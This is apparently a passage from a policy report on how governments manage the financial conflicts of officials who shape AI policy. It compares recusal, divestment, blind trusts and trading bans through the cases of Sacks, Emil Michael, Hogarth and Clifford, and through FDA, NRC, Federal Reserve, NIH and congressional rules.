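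The first waiver, dated 5 March, concerned digital assets. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted from it at length in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of digital-asset investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he had sold all his cryptocurrency before the administration began. The Daily Hodl (2025) reported that he also sold his shares in the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood, and had started to sell his interests in roughly 90 venture funds because they might later invest in digital assets.

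Sacks kept some hard-to-sell stakes in private digital-asset companies through Craft. The White House said they made up less than 3.8% of his total investment assets and concluded they were not substantial enough to affect the integrity of his services. According to a later letter from Senator Warren's office (2025), it also noted that special government employees serve "on a temporary basis".

The second waiver, in June, covered AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was apparently selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta. By December he had sold those and his Amazon holdings, but he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The New York Times counted 449. Craft's investments include the AI coding start-up Replit and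 the defence contractor Anduril, according to the Revolving Door Project's critical profile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). The count is a poor measure of how much money was at stake, and "ties to AI" could now describe many software companies.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. She told NPR, in a report republished by Michigan Public, that they were meant to let Sacks profit from his position and were "like a presidential pardon in advance". She also objected that the March waiver gave percentages but no dollar amounts (Loizos, 2025, *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*).

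The missing amounts matter a great deal for a billionaire. For someone with $1 billion of investments, a 3.8% stake is $38 million, more than 2,500 times the $15,000 exemption. A 10% rise in that stake would be worth $3.8 million. If agencies judged by percentages alone, richer officials could stand to gain more from their own decisions. There is still a case for considering percentages, since a rich person may care less about each extra dollar, and agencies do weigh an interest against the person's other assets.

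Sacks replied on his podcast that the job had substantially reduced his net worth, because he had divested "hundreds of millions of dollars" in promising companies. He accused the Times of mischaracterising or ignoring the facts, and the newspaper stood by its reporting. The sales were a sacrifice, and they removed his interest in some of the companies with the most to gain from federal policy. But what he could gain from his next decision depends on the holdings he kept.

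Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The March waiver, as Warren quoted it, described a consultation with the office but left the decision to "the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House. Warren asked the office whether it had supported the waiver and when the White House had consulted it, since Trump had removed the office's director the month before the waiver.

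The March waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, meaning matters such as regulations that affect a whole class of companies without involving specific parties. On that wording, Sacks would still have had to stay out of a contract or investigation involving a company in which he had a disqualifying interest. In the model in the previous section, a waiver brings back the temptation that recusal removes and also lifts the section 208 penalty (F) for taking part in the matters it covers, although bribery, for example, would still be a crime.

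### When the whole job is AI

Recusal works best when an official has only a few conflicts and plenty of other work. David Bernhardt, interior secretary in Trump's first term, had so many potential conflicts that he reportedly carried a card listing them, and he recused himself from several decisions, according to ProPublica. Such a card would be little use to an official whose conflict is with the subject of the job rather than with named parties.

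Officials with stakes in more companies have to recuse more often. Suppose an industry has 2,000 AI companies and a decision affects ten of them at random. An official with a stake in one company has a 0.5% chance of having to recuse, while an official with stakes in 400 has a chance of about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A rule that affects the whole industry would require both to recuse. In practice, the companies with the most business before the government are not a random sample, but an adviser with hundreds of AI investments would still have to miss most of the important meetings.

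If an official steps aside, someone else has to do the work. The official can't hand it to a deputy and supervise closely, because active supervision counts as taking part. An unsupervised deputy may still favor the official's interests, knowing that the official will decide on their next promotion. The replacement may also have a conflict of interest, since ties to AI companies are common among political appointees.

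Outsiders can't easily check whether an official has stepped aside, because the official must stay out of the matter but often doesn't have to file a written statement unless an ethics agreement or an agency requires one. Officials who assign their own work are responsible for keeping themselves out of the matter. A supervisor can handle this in a short conversation with a junior employee who has one shareholding that creates a conflict, but for someone who runs AI policy, it would take constant attention from a person with the authority to stop them.

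The government can therefore leave much of the work in such a post undone, waive the conflict or require the official to sell. A waiver may be reasonable if the person has rare expertise and the remaining stake is small both in dollars and as a percentage. It is harder to justify for a broad policy job than for a technical one, because the adviser has more discretion and others find it harder to tell whether the advice was sound. Sacks, for example, helped shape the December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. Regardless of what he owned, there were public arguments for that policy, including the cost to start-ups of complying with 50 sets of rules. He left the adviser post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto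 Czar*).

### Evidence from drug committees

The FDA has long let outside experts with declared financial ties vote on its advisory committees, often under waivers. These experts advise the agency on whether to approve a drug, and their votes offer a rare chance to compare people with and without a stake in the same decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency agreed with its advisers in most cases from 2010 to 2021.

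*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or consultant had a conflict in 73% of the meetings, and 28% of individual members and voting consultants had one. According to Lenzer's *Conflicts of interest are common at FDA*, excluding these people would have made the votes less favourable to the drug under review but would not have changed the majority in any of the cases studied.

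The link between conflicts and votes was weak. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that people with any conflict were about 10% more likely to favour the drug. If half of the members without ties voted for a drug, about 55% of those with ties would. The ties may not have caused the difference, since companies may hire experts who already think well of their drugs. On the other hand, removing conflicted members' votes after the fact doesn't remove any effect their arguments had on how the others voted.

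Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a larger data set of 1,379 committee members and grouped them by the pattern of their ties. Members with ties only to the company behind the drug were more likely to vote in its favour. The bias was especially strong among those who sat on that company's advisory boards. Members with ties to many companies showed no such bias on average. However, RAPS described a later paper that disputed whether members' conflicts affect committee decisions at all.

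One likely reason for Pham-Kanter's result is that ties to competitors cancel out. Approval of a new drug helps its maker but may take sales from rivals. Someone paid by all of these companies has no clear financial reason to vote either way. Experts who work for many companies may also be in such demand that they don't need to please any one of them.

Some ties are indirect, and a search for personal payments would miss them. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who are active in advocacy groups funded by drug companies. An adviser on AI from a university or charity that depends on an AI developer's donations could have a similar tie.

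An official with hundreds of AI investments may be safer than an official with one when the decision is which of several companies should win a contract, but not when the decision affects all the companies in the same way. Suppose an official has $100,000 in each of four competing AI companies. If a contract raised the winner's shares by 9% and lowered each rival's by 3%, the official would gain $9,000 on one holding and lose $9,000 on the other three. If the decision were instead to drop a safety test that all four must pass, and each company's shares rose by 3%, the official would gain $12,000. Pham-Kanter's finding is therefore least reassuring for rules that affect a whole industry, which Sacks's March waiver allowed him to work on.

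## Selling holdings and blind trusts

An official who has sold their AI shares can attend every meeting on AI. Nobody has to keep a list of companies the official must avoid, or wonder whether a deputy is making decisions to please them. Divestment therefore suits the posts where recusal works worst. The official bears the cost, giving up any later gain on the shares and perhaps owing tax on the gain so far.

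### How a US official sells

Before the Senate votes on them, nominees for senior posts usually agree which holdings they will sell. They do this in an ethics agreement, a letter to the ethics office of the agency they hope to join. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, signed one on 20 March 2025, after President Trump nominated him as under secretary of defense for research and engineering (Office of Government Ethics, 2025). That post now includes the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies.

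Michael promised to sell 33 holdings, including shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, within 90 days of his confirmation. He also promised to stay out of particular matters that affected a holding until he had sold it, and to consult ethics officials before buying any of the holdings back.

Start-ups had given him shares and options, some of which had not yet vested. In most cases he would forfeit the unvested part unless the company let it vest before he took office. If a company did so, he would for two years stay out of contracts and other matters to which it was a party, presumably because early vesting is a kind of parting gift.

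Under section 1043 of the tax code (Government Publishing Office, 2015), the president or the director of the Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture if a sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules. An official with a certificate can defer tax on the gain by putting the proceeds into US government debt or an approved diversified fund within 60 days of the sale. The tax is then due when the official sells the new investment.

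An official who wants this benefit has to get the certificate before selling, which can delay the sale. The Office of Government Ethics' *Certification of Ethics Agreement Compliance*, the form officials use to report that they have kept their promises, advises them to request certificates as soon as possible.

A 2026 *Certificate of Divestiture* from the Office of Government Ethics notes that the tax deferral covers capital gains but not ordinary compensation income. That would matter to someone leaving an AI company, because US law taxes part of what employees receive in shares as pay. The statute also excludes special government employees, so David Sacks did not qualify for the deferral in that role. Advisers who come from industry for a few months may therefore owe more tax when they sell than a cabinet secretary would.

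### What the deferral is worth

Suppose an official bought shares for $200,000 and sells them for $1 million. Without a certificate, she pays $190,400 in tax on her $800,000 gain, at the top federal long-term rate of 23.8%, and has $809,600 left to reinvest. With one, she can put the full $1 million into a fund, but for tax purposes the fund counts as having cost her only $200,000. If the fund grows by 6% a year and she sells it after ten years, the results are:

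| | With a certificate | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Amount reinvested | $1,000,000 | $809,600 |
| Value after ten years | $1,790,848 | $1,449,871 |
| Taxable gain at that point | $1,590,848 | $640,271 |
| Tax at that point | $378,622 | $152,384 |
| Left after tax | $1,412,226 | $1,297,486 |

She ends up about $115,000 better off, or $64,000 in today's money if we discount at 6%. In effect the government has lent her $190,400 without interest, and her benefit is what she earns on the loan after tax:

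benefit = T × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) × (1 − t)

T is the tax deferred, r the annual return, n the number of years and t the tax rate. If she sold after four years, the benefit would be only $38,000. If she put $700,000 into the fund and spent the rest, she would immediately owe tax on $300,000 of the gain.

Congress created the certificate in 1989 to encourage talented people to join the government, according to Fortune (2024). Four members of President Biden's cabinet sought to use it, including Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen. Two tax specialists interviewed by Fortune rejected the word "loophole", and one described the certificate as a way to reduce the cost of public service.

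A certificate of divestiture largely removes a penalty for selling, since an official who kept her shares would also have put off the tax. But it also lets her move from one company's shares into a diversified fund without paying tax first, which other investors can't do. For someone whose fortune is in a single AI company, diversifying could be worth more than the interest-free loan that the tax deferral provides. The deferral can also become permanent, because US heirs generally owe no income tax on gains made before the owner's death. The Office of Government Ethics has a policy of refusing certificates that would give "an unfair and unintended benefit".

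### Emil Michael's xAI shares

Senator Warren (2025) wrote to Emil Michael before his confirmation about his ties to technology companies that might seek Pentagon contracts. His holdings included a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Most of the dates below come from IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, which drew on his ethics filings.

- **March 2025:** Michael disclosed a stake in xAI worth $500,000 to $1 million, held through an entity called KQ Partners. His ethics agreement named neither xAI nor KQ Partners.
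- **May 2025:** The Senate confirmed him, as Stanford Law School's *Emil Michael, JD ’98, Confirmed as Undersecretary of Defense* records, and he took office. The 90 days he had to sell the listed holdings ran out in August.
- **July 2025:** The Pentagon chose xAI's chatbot, Grok, as one of four commercial AI tools for the military.
- **18 December 2025:** The Office of Government Ethics issued a certificate of divestiture for his xAI stake.
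- **22 December 2025:** The Pentagon announced an agreement to offer xAI's systems on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform.
- **9 January 2026:** Michael sold the stake for between $5 million and $25 million.

The stake therefore gained between $4 million ($5 million less $1 million) and $24.5 million ($25 million less $500,000) after he disclosed it. IBTimes UK put the gain at $24 million, which is near the top of that range, but the exact figure is not known. Neither the price he originally paid nor the buyer's name is public.

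The Pentagon's decisions may have contributed little to this rise, since investors were paying more for AI companies in general. But if the two deals had together added even 2% to xAI's value, that would account for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 of the sale price.

Richard Painter, the former Bush ethics lawyer, said the dealings sounded "pretty weird". He said no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI stock while working on AI, because the official would have "a very high chance of violating the criminal statute". A Pentagon spokesperson, Sean Parnell, replied that Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" and that any claims otherwise were false. The Pentagon did not answer more specific questions.

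The legal position depends largely on whether Michael took part in the xAI decisions. He had promised to stay out of any particular matter that affected his finances, which covered xAI even though his agreement did not name it. An agreement with one company is clearly a particular matter, and the exemption for small holdings doesn't cover private companies. If he stepped aside or had a waiver, he could lawfully have held the shares throughout, so the dates alone don't establish whether he broke the law.

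The sale came late. An index from the Office of Government Ethics lists certificates 116 to 119 for Michael, and then number 297, which is probably the one for xAI. He seems to have dealt with other holdings months earlier. By the time the Pentagon announced the December agreement, the ethics office had determined that he needed to sell.

The tax rules did not penalise the delay. If his taxable gain was between $4 million and $24.5 million and he reinvested everything as section 1043 requires, he could put off paying roughly $1 million to $5.8 million in federal tax. Congress could give officials a reason to sell early by limiting the deferral to gains they made before taking office.

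### The holdings he kept

Michael's agreement let him keep his stock in Perplexity, an AI search company, as long as he stayed out of matters affecting the company. His filing valued the stock at $2 million to $10 million, according to Gizmodo. In March 2026, Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* reported that he still had a stake in Perplexity while he was helping to drive the decision to blacklist Anthropic. He had been negotiating with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, over how the military could use Anthropic's models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026).

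It isn't clear that Perplexity stood to gain from the blacklisting. It competes with Anthropic for some users, but it has also offered Anthropic's models to its own subscribers. Lawyers could argue at length over whether the blacklisting had a direct and predictable effect on Perplexity's value. The question would not have arisen if Michael had sold the stock on taking office.

Ethics officials also have to predict what a job will involve. They let Michael keep a stake in Cerebras, which designs AI chips, because they thought stepping aside from matters affecting it would not substantially limit his work. He now also sits on the president's AI task force, and he has threatened measures including export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A judgement that was reasonable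 in March 2025 may need review when the job changes.

### The price on the day of appointment

In the earlier model of temptation, a sale reduces the stake (s) to zero, but only from the day of the sale. Until then, the official gains from anything that raises the price, and keeps that gain after selling. Having to sell soon could increase the temptation, because a decision that raises the price for a few weeks earns the seller as much as one that raises it permanently.

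Sales of private shares are more likely to be delayed. The shares have no daily market price, the company can often block a transfer, and the few willing buyers may want months to examine the accounts. Many of the most valuable stakes in AI start-ups are private shares.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the UK government's AI taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, which were all within the taskforce's scope. According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, he sold his shares in the first three. He also sold his shares in Faculty, an AI company outside the taskforce's scope.

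Hogarth received the price as of June 2023, whatever the shares were worth when he sold them. If a stake had been worth £100,000 when he was appointed and £300,000 when he sold it, he would have received £100,000 and the buyer would have gained the other £200,000. He therefore had nothing to gain from pushing up the price in the meantime. If Michael had sold on similar terms, at the value he disclosed in March 2025, he would have received at most $1 million.

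Under this method, the buyer gets a bargain if the price has risen, so it matters that the buyer is not a friend or business partner who might return the favour. If the price has fallen, no outsider will want to pay the old one, so an official who hasn't found a buyer on the first day still has a reason to protect the company from bad news. Signing a contract on the first day, with payment to follow, would solve this if the official could find a buyer that quickly.

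Hogarth kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. This may be the best option for shares that nobody will buy. An official could, for example, promise any later profit to charity, but might still care about the company's success for other reasons.

He also remained a partner at the investment firm Plural and agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. He therefore still needed to recuse himself, even though he had sold his personal shares.

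The public learned these terms slowly. When a House of Lords committee asked about them, the department's most senior civil servant, Munby (2023), replied that she had reviewed Hogarth's holdings in detail but that their signed agreement was too commercially sensitive to publish. In the US, Michael's agreement was meant to be posted publicly from the start. Michael still did not sell the xAI shares promptly, and Hogarth's private agreement dealt better with the gains he might have made in office.

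### Matt Clifford's 449 companies

Selling is much harder for someone who owns part of an investment firm. Matt Clifford led the 2024 review behind the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan and became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. The adviser's post was unpaid. A minister told Parliament that Clifford had declared his interests and agreed with the department how to manage any conflicts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford*.

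Matt Clifford sold his shares in Faculty, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). But he also co-owned Entrepreneur First, an investment firm with stakes in 449 technology companies. According to *Revealed*, Democracy for Sale obtained the full list through a freedom of information request after the department refused to publish it. He also had dozens of holdings in his own name, bringing the total to nearly 500.

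Many of these companies were probably tiny, and some presumably had little to do with AI, but a national plan to promote AI could raise the value of a large number of them. Selling his stake in Faculty removed one of Clifford's conflicts but barely reduced this wider interest. To remove it, he would have had to sell his share of the firm he co-founded, which is a lot to ask of an unpaid adviser. The government could instead have given the job to someone else, or limited it to advice that others would check.

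A new job can also create a stake that selling shares would not remove. In September 2026 Clifford took a senior post at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from any ARIA business that concerned the company, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), a letter asking ministers why they had at first accepted this arrangement. The chair of another parliamentary committee called it a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford then resigned as ARIA's chair, saying he did not want his new role to become a distraction (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). He agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a successor.

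### What makes a trust blind

A blind trust lets an official stay invested without knowing which assets they own, because an independent trustee buys and sells the assets. The official may learn the trust's total value, but not which company made it grow.

A blind trust isn't blind at first, because the official who set it up knows which assets went into it. US law therefore counts each original asset as the official's own until the trustee reports that it has been sold or is worth less than $1,000.

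Suppose an official puts $8 million in listed shares and a $2 million stake in a private AI start-up into a blind trust. The trustee could replace the listed shares within days, but the start-up stake might stay in the trust for years. The official would know it was there and could estimate its value from news of each funding round, so the trust would not reduce their conflict of interest in decisions about that company.

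A founder with most of their wealth in one AI company is the clearest example of this problem. One partial answer is a screen, a form of recusal in which staff intercept any business that concerns the company before it reaches the official. A screen is more reliable than leaving officials to police themselves, but it can't help much when most of what the official does affects the company.

Many trusts are not blind. Michael remained trustee of two family trusts, so he could know what they owned, and his agreement required him to step aside from matters affecting their holdings. Under the agreement, any investment manager he used also needed his approval before buying anything other than cash, broad funds or government debt.

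Michael has to know what he owns so that he can stay out of decisions that affect it, whereas the owner of a blind trust must not know what it holds, so that they can't favour those holdings. Either approach can work. The worst arrangement is a mix of the two, in which a manager trades freely but the owner can still find out what was bought.

Even a properly blind trust, like a broad fund, leaves its owner with an interest in the industry as a whole, because the owner can guess that a sensible trustee has bought Nvidia and Microsoft. Presidents don't have to use a blind trust or sell anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that President Trump bought Microsoft and Amazon shares months before the Pentagon announced deals with both companies.

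### Evidence on divestment

Very little research has tested whether selling holdings changes officials' decisions. The closest evidence comes from the former bank investors in Tahoun and van Lent's study, but they chose to sell rather than being required to by an ethics agreement.

Comparing an official's decisions before and after a sale would be difficult, because officials who follow the rules make no decisions about the company until they have sold their shares. A better study might compare officials who had to sell AI shares with colleagues in similar posts who never owned any. If the sellers still favoured the industry more than their colleagues did, that would suggest they already held those views when they took the job and selling came too late to change them.

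It is just as unclear how much divestment rules discourage people from joining the government. Some capable people presumably turn down jobs because they would have to sell their holdings, but they rarely say so publicly, so nobody knows how many people the certificate of divestiture has persuaded to accept.

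## Bans on holding, trading and private business

A ban forbids everyone in a post from owning certain assets, making certain trades or taking certain outside work, whatever they are working on. To enforce a ban on holdings, an ethics officer only has to compare an official's holdings with a list of forbidden ones. The officer doesn't have to decide whether a matter is particular or whether its effect on a company is direct and predictable. An official breaks the rule by buying a forbidden share, before making any decision that the share could influence.

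A ban also burdens people who have no real conflict. Suppose 300 people at an agency own AI shares, and only 30 of them ever handle a matter that would affect those shares. Recusal would burden only those 30, though some might fail to notice or disclose their conflict. A ban would make all 300 sell, 270 of them needlessly. But at an agency that only tests AI models, nearly all 300 would eventually have a conflict, so few of the sales would be needless.

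### The East India Company

In the 1760s the East India Company, a British trading company, began ruling Bengal through poorly paid employees. Many made their money by trading on their own account and accepting presents from Indian rulers, and some went home with fortunes. By 1772 Bengal had suffered a terrible famine, and the company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy.

Parliament responded with the Regulating Act of 1773, which barred the governor-general, the councillors and the judges from private trade and from taking presents. It also set high salaries of £25,000 a year for the governor-general and £10,000 for each councillor. Pitt's India Act of 1784 treated taking a present as extortion.

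Punishing people for breaking these rules proved difficult. The House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, partly over presents, but the trial lasted seven years and ended in acquittal. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, raised the pay of district revenue collectors and stopped them from trading privately. Higher pay raises the penalty (F) in the earlier model of temptation, because an official who is dismissed loses more. Cornwallis changed the pay and the rules together, so it is hard to tell which had more effect.

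### Nuclear regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, forbids covered employees, their spouses and their minor children to own securities issued by any company on a list it publishes (NRC, 1994). The ban applies to holdings "in any amount" and includes bonds and options (NRC, 2025). The general exemption for small holdings, by contrast, would let most other officials own up to $15,000 of securities in a company on the list and still work on its contracts.

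According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the ban covers companies that hold or seek a licence for a nuclear power plant or major fuel facility, companies that make reactors, and certain funds that concentrate on energy or utilities. Most of these companies already deal with the regulator, so it can compile much of the list from its own files. It doesn't have to decide which companies have "ties to" nuclear power, a phrase that could cover a large part of American industry.

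According to the NRC's *Security Ownership Restrictions*, the ban applies to all senior employees and to junior ones with regulatory responsibilities. Anyone who would owe capital gains tax on a forced sale can ask for a certificate of divestiture. A separate NRC list of positions excludes junior staff in offices such as information technology and personnel. It also excludes special government employees, except judges who hear licensing cases and members of the advisory committee on reactor safety.

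The ban on utility shares is a light burden, since a nuclear inspector can still invest in nearly everything else. It has lasted for more than 30 years, which suggests that the agency can recruit under it. Someone would have to compare these regulators with similar ones who kept their utility shares to find out whether the ban has made decisions about reactors any fairer.

### The Federal Reserve

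The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had bans before 2020, but they covered too few assets. Officials who knew its confidential plans could not own shares in banks or in the main dealers in government bonds. The presidents of its regional banks could hold no more than $50,000 in Treasury bonds and notes. Officials also could not trade around the meetings that set interest rates. Otherwise, officials could buy and sell shares much like anyone else.

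Three Fed officials left their posts early after making trades in 2020. The Fed had stepped in to support the markets early that year, as the pandemic hit. Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, made several trades of more than $1 million each during the year, Fortune (2024) reported. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, traded in property trusts that invested in mortgage securities, a type of asset the Fed was buying. Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice chair, sold a fund on 24 February and bought it back three days later, before the chair, Jerome Powell, signalled a possible rate cut, according to Banking Dive.

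The Fed's inspector general cleared Kaplan of breaking any rule. Carroll (2024) explains in *Report of Investigation on the Closing of 22-0030-I Reserve Bank Trading Activity* that the criminal conflict statute did not apply because the Fed's emergency measures were broad policies for a large and diverse group of people, and so were not a "particular matter". Kaplan had also stopped trading from 23 March to 30 April, when ethics officials were asking for a voluntary pause. Rosengren had left 15 trades in property trusts off a disclosure form. Carroll thought that both men's trading created an appearance of a conflict and that the old rules did too little to support public confidence.

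A policy can be too broad for the recusal statute to cover, as with Doug Burgum's work on data centres, but a ban applies however broad the policy is.

The Fed announced stricter rules in 2021, and they took effect in 2022. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy on Investment and Trading for Committee Participants* (2022), which it reaffirmed in January 2026, contains these main restrictions:

| Rule for senior officials | What it guards against |
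|---|---|
| No buying of individual shares or funds that concentrate on one sector | New stakes in particular companies or industries |
| No holding of Treasury bonds and notes, individual bonds, cryptocurrencies, commodities or foreign currencies | Stakes in assets that are especially sensitive to interest rates or Fed policy |
| No derivatives, short sales or investing with borrowed money | Large bets for a small outlay, including bets on a fall |
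| 45 days' notice of a trade, then approval | Trades on news that is about to come out |
| Shares and funds kept for at least a year | Quick profits |
| No trading around meetings or in periods of market stress | Trades when officials know much more than the public |

Officials cannot withdraw a notice, so they have to commit to a trade before they know what the news will be. If they could withdraw it, an official might announce a sale every month and go through with it only when she had learned of bad news that the public had not yet heard. The 45-day notice period is roughly the gap between two regular meetings. AI policy has no such timetable, and an official may know about a change in export rules months before the public does, so a similar rule for AI might need a longer notice period.

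The Fed's rules stop officials from buying individual shares but mostly let them keep those they already own, so the rules are less strict than they look. They also apply to spouses and minor children, but spouses may keep shares they get through their own jobs. Waivers for individual officials require "unusual and exigent circumstances".

Adriana Kugler, who joined the Fed's board in September 2023, broke these rules. In 2024 she acknowledged that four purchases of Apple and Cava shares had violated them, according to *Ex-Fed Governor Kugler quit after more trading violations* (Omeokwe, 2025). Documents released in November 2025 revealed more trades, including a purchase of Cava shares six days before a meeting. Kugler said her spouse had made some trades without her knowledge and had not intended to break any rules. According to a Fed official, she asked for a waiver in July 2025 to deal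 with holdings the rules didn't allow, and Powell refused. She resigned in August without giving a reason, and the inspector general opened an investigation.

A flat ban made these breaches easy to establish, because nobody had to show that owning Apple shares would change a vote on interest rates, or even that Kugler knew about the purchases. The breaches were harder to detect, because most ethics officers, Carroll notes, had relied on trust and did not check brokerage statements, so they could not spot a trade that an official failed to report. The Federal Reserve (2024) then gave itself the power to demand statements from staff with access to the most sensitive information, and the current policy requires them from every senior official it covers.

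The case of Raphael Bostic of the Atlanta Fed mostly predates the 2022 rules. ABC News' *Fed official broke ethics rules but didn't violate insider trading laws* describes trades that investment managers made for Bostic over about five years from 2017, some during blackout periods. Bostic said he didn't know about the trades at first. A spouse or manager trading for an official can easily break a ban, so the official needs to give them the list of forbidden assets too.

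### The National Institutes of Health and the loss of experts

The most common objection to bans is that they drive away the people a government most needs. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, loosened its limits on consulting in 1995, partly to attract good scientists. In 2003, newspapers revealed that senior NIH scientists had accepted large consulting fees from drug companies.

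In February 2005 the NIH banned its staff from consulting for drug and biotechnology companies. It also told thousands of employees to sell their shares in such companies. After scientists protested, the final rule that August kept the consulting ban but applied the limits on shares to only about 200 senior staff, who could still own up to $15,000 in each company.

Zinner and colleagues (2010), in *Tightening Conflict-of-Interest Policies*, surveyed NIH scientists a few years later. Most thought the rules were too restrictive and got in the way of the agency's mission, and far fewer had ties to industry than before. But the usual measures of their research output had not fallen. This is somewhat reassuring, although a survey of current staff misses scientists who had left or never applied.

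Even a very expensive requirement to sell assets may not deter candidates for the most senior posts. When President Trump nominated Kevin Warsh to chair the Fed, Warsh had well over $100 million in assets, including stakes in SpaceX and various AI ventures, according to Reuters' *Fed nominee Warsh's holdings include SpaceX, Polymarket, crypto and AI* (2026). Kitco's *Incoming Fed chair Warsh details first round of asset divestments* (2026) reports that he agreed to sell "virtually all" of his financial assets, and he took the job. But few candidates are as rich or are offered such a powerful post, so his choice is weak evidence of whether a 30-year-old engineer would leave an AI developer to test models for the government.

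An engineer like that usually loses more by forfeiting unvested shares than by selling vested ones at a fair price, especially if she can defer the tax on the sale. If she gave up $1.5 million in unvested shares to take a two-year government post, an extra $100,000 a year in salary would make up only $200,000 of it. Cornwallis could pay officials enough to replace much of what they had earned from private trade, but few governments could do the same for staff from leading AI companies.

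The NIH's final rule suggests a compromise in which an agency applies the strictest limits to people who make or shape decisions and lets junior specialists keep some holdings, provided they stay out of matters that affect those holdings. The risk is that a junior specialist's technical finding can settle a decision that a senior official merely signs.

### Congress

Members of Congress can still trade individual shares as long as they report the trades. Leaders of both parties say they want to change this, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law. The leaders disagree about whether members should have to sell the shares they already own and whether a ban should cover the president.

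| | Restore Trust in Congress Act | Stop Insider Trading Act, July 2026 | Revised bill, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials covered | Members of Congress | Members of Congress | Members of Congress, Supreme Court justices, the president and the vice president |
| Shares they already own | Must sell | May keep; 7 to 14 days' notice before a sale | At least 7 days' notice before a sale |
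| Progress | No committee hearing | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate | House vote expected the following week |

The House passed the July bill by 232 votes to 198. AP's *House votes to limit stock trading by members of Congress* (2026) quotes Chip Roy, a Republican who preferred to make members sell their stocks but voted for the weaker bill because "you got to build a coalition". The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, urged Congress to reject the bill because members could still profit from their positions. Republicans had added to the bill a requirement that voters show photo identification. Thomas Massie, a Republican critic, said the aim was to make Democrats vote against the trading ban so that Republicans could use that vote in the election.

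The Senate blocked the bill on 30 September, when it got 53 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. After Democrats won control of Congress in November, their leaders promised their own ban, according to Smith (2026), in *Schumer, Jeffries Pledge To Ban Stock Trading By Members Of Congress*. House Republicans tried again before losing their majority. They pulled a vote on 1 December because some of their own members thought the new bill too weak, according to Griffiths (2026), in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*. Three days later they unveiled the version that covers all three branches, as ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026) reports. That version still lets officials keep the shares they already own.

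A ban on buying stops members from using what they learn in office to acquire new stakes, but it lets them keep the stakes they already have. A member who takes office with $1 million of Nvidia shares would still have just as much to gain from looser export controls. The ban might even make the member keep the shares longer, since the member couldn't buy them back after selling.

The July bill would also have let members buy shares in private companies (Grayer, 2026, *House passes bill to restrict lawmaker stock trading*). This is a large exception for AI, because a member could invest in a start-up that is seeking government contracts.

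The penalties are low as well. Under the July bill, a member who broke the rules would pay $2,000 or 10% of the value of the trade, whichever was greater, and forfeit the profit. Suppose a member secretly bought $100,000 of shares before good news that raised their price by 20%. If nobody found out, the member would gain $20,000. If somebody did, the member would lose the profit and pay $10,000. With p as the chance of detection, the trade would pay on average when

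(1 − p) × $20,000 > p × $10,000

which is true whenever p is below two-thirds. Insider-trading law and angry voters would add to the deterrent, but the bill's own penalty would not be enough for a trade that a member had a good chance of hiding.

The dispute over the president's trades shows another attraction of a flat ban. In a letter to Trump published by Senator Warren's office (2026), senators counted 3,555 trades in the first three months of 2026, made by the president "or someone on your behalf". They include purchases on 6 January of up to $1 million in Nvidia shares and up to $100,000 in shares of AMD, another chip designer. A week later, the administration loosened export controls on both companies' chips.

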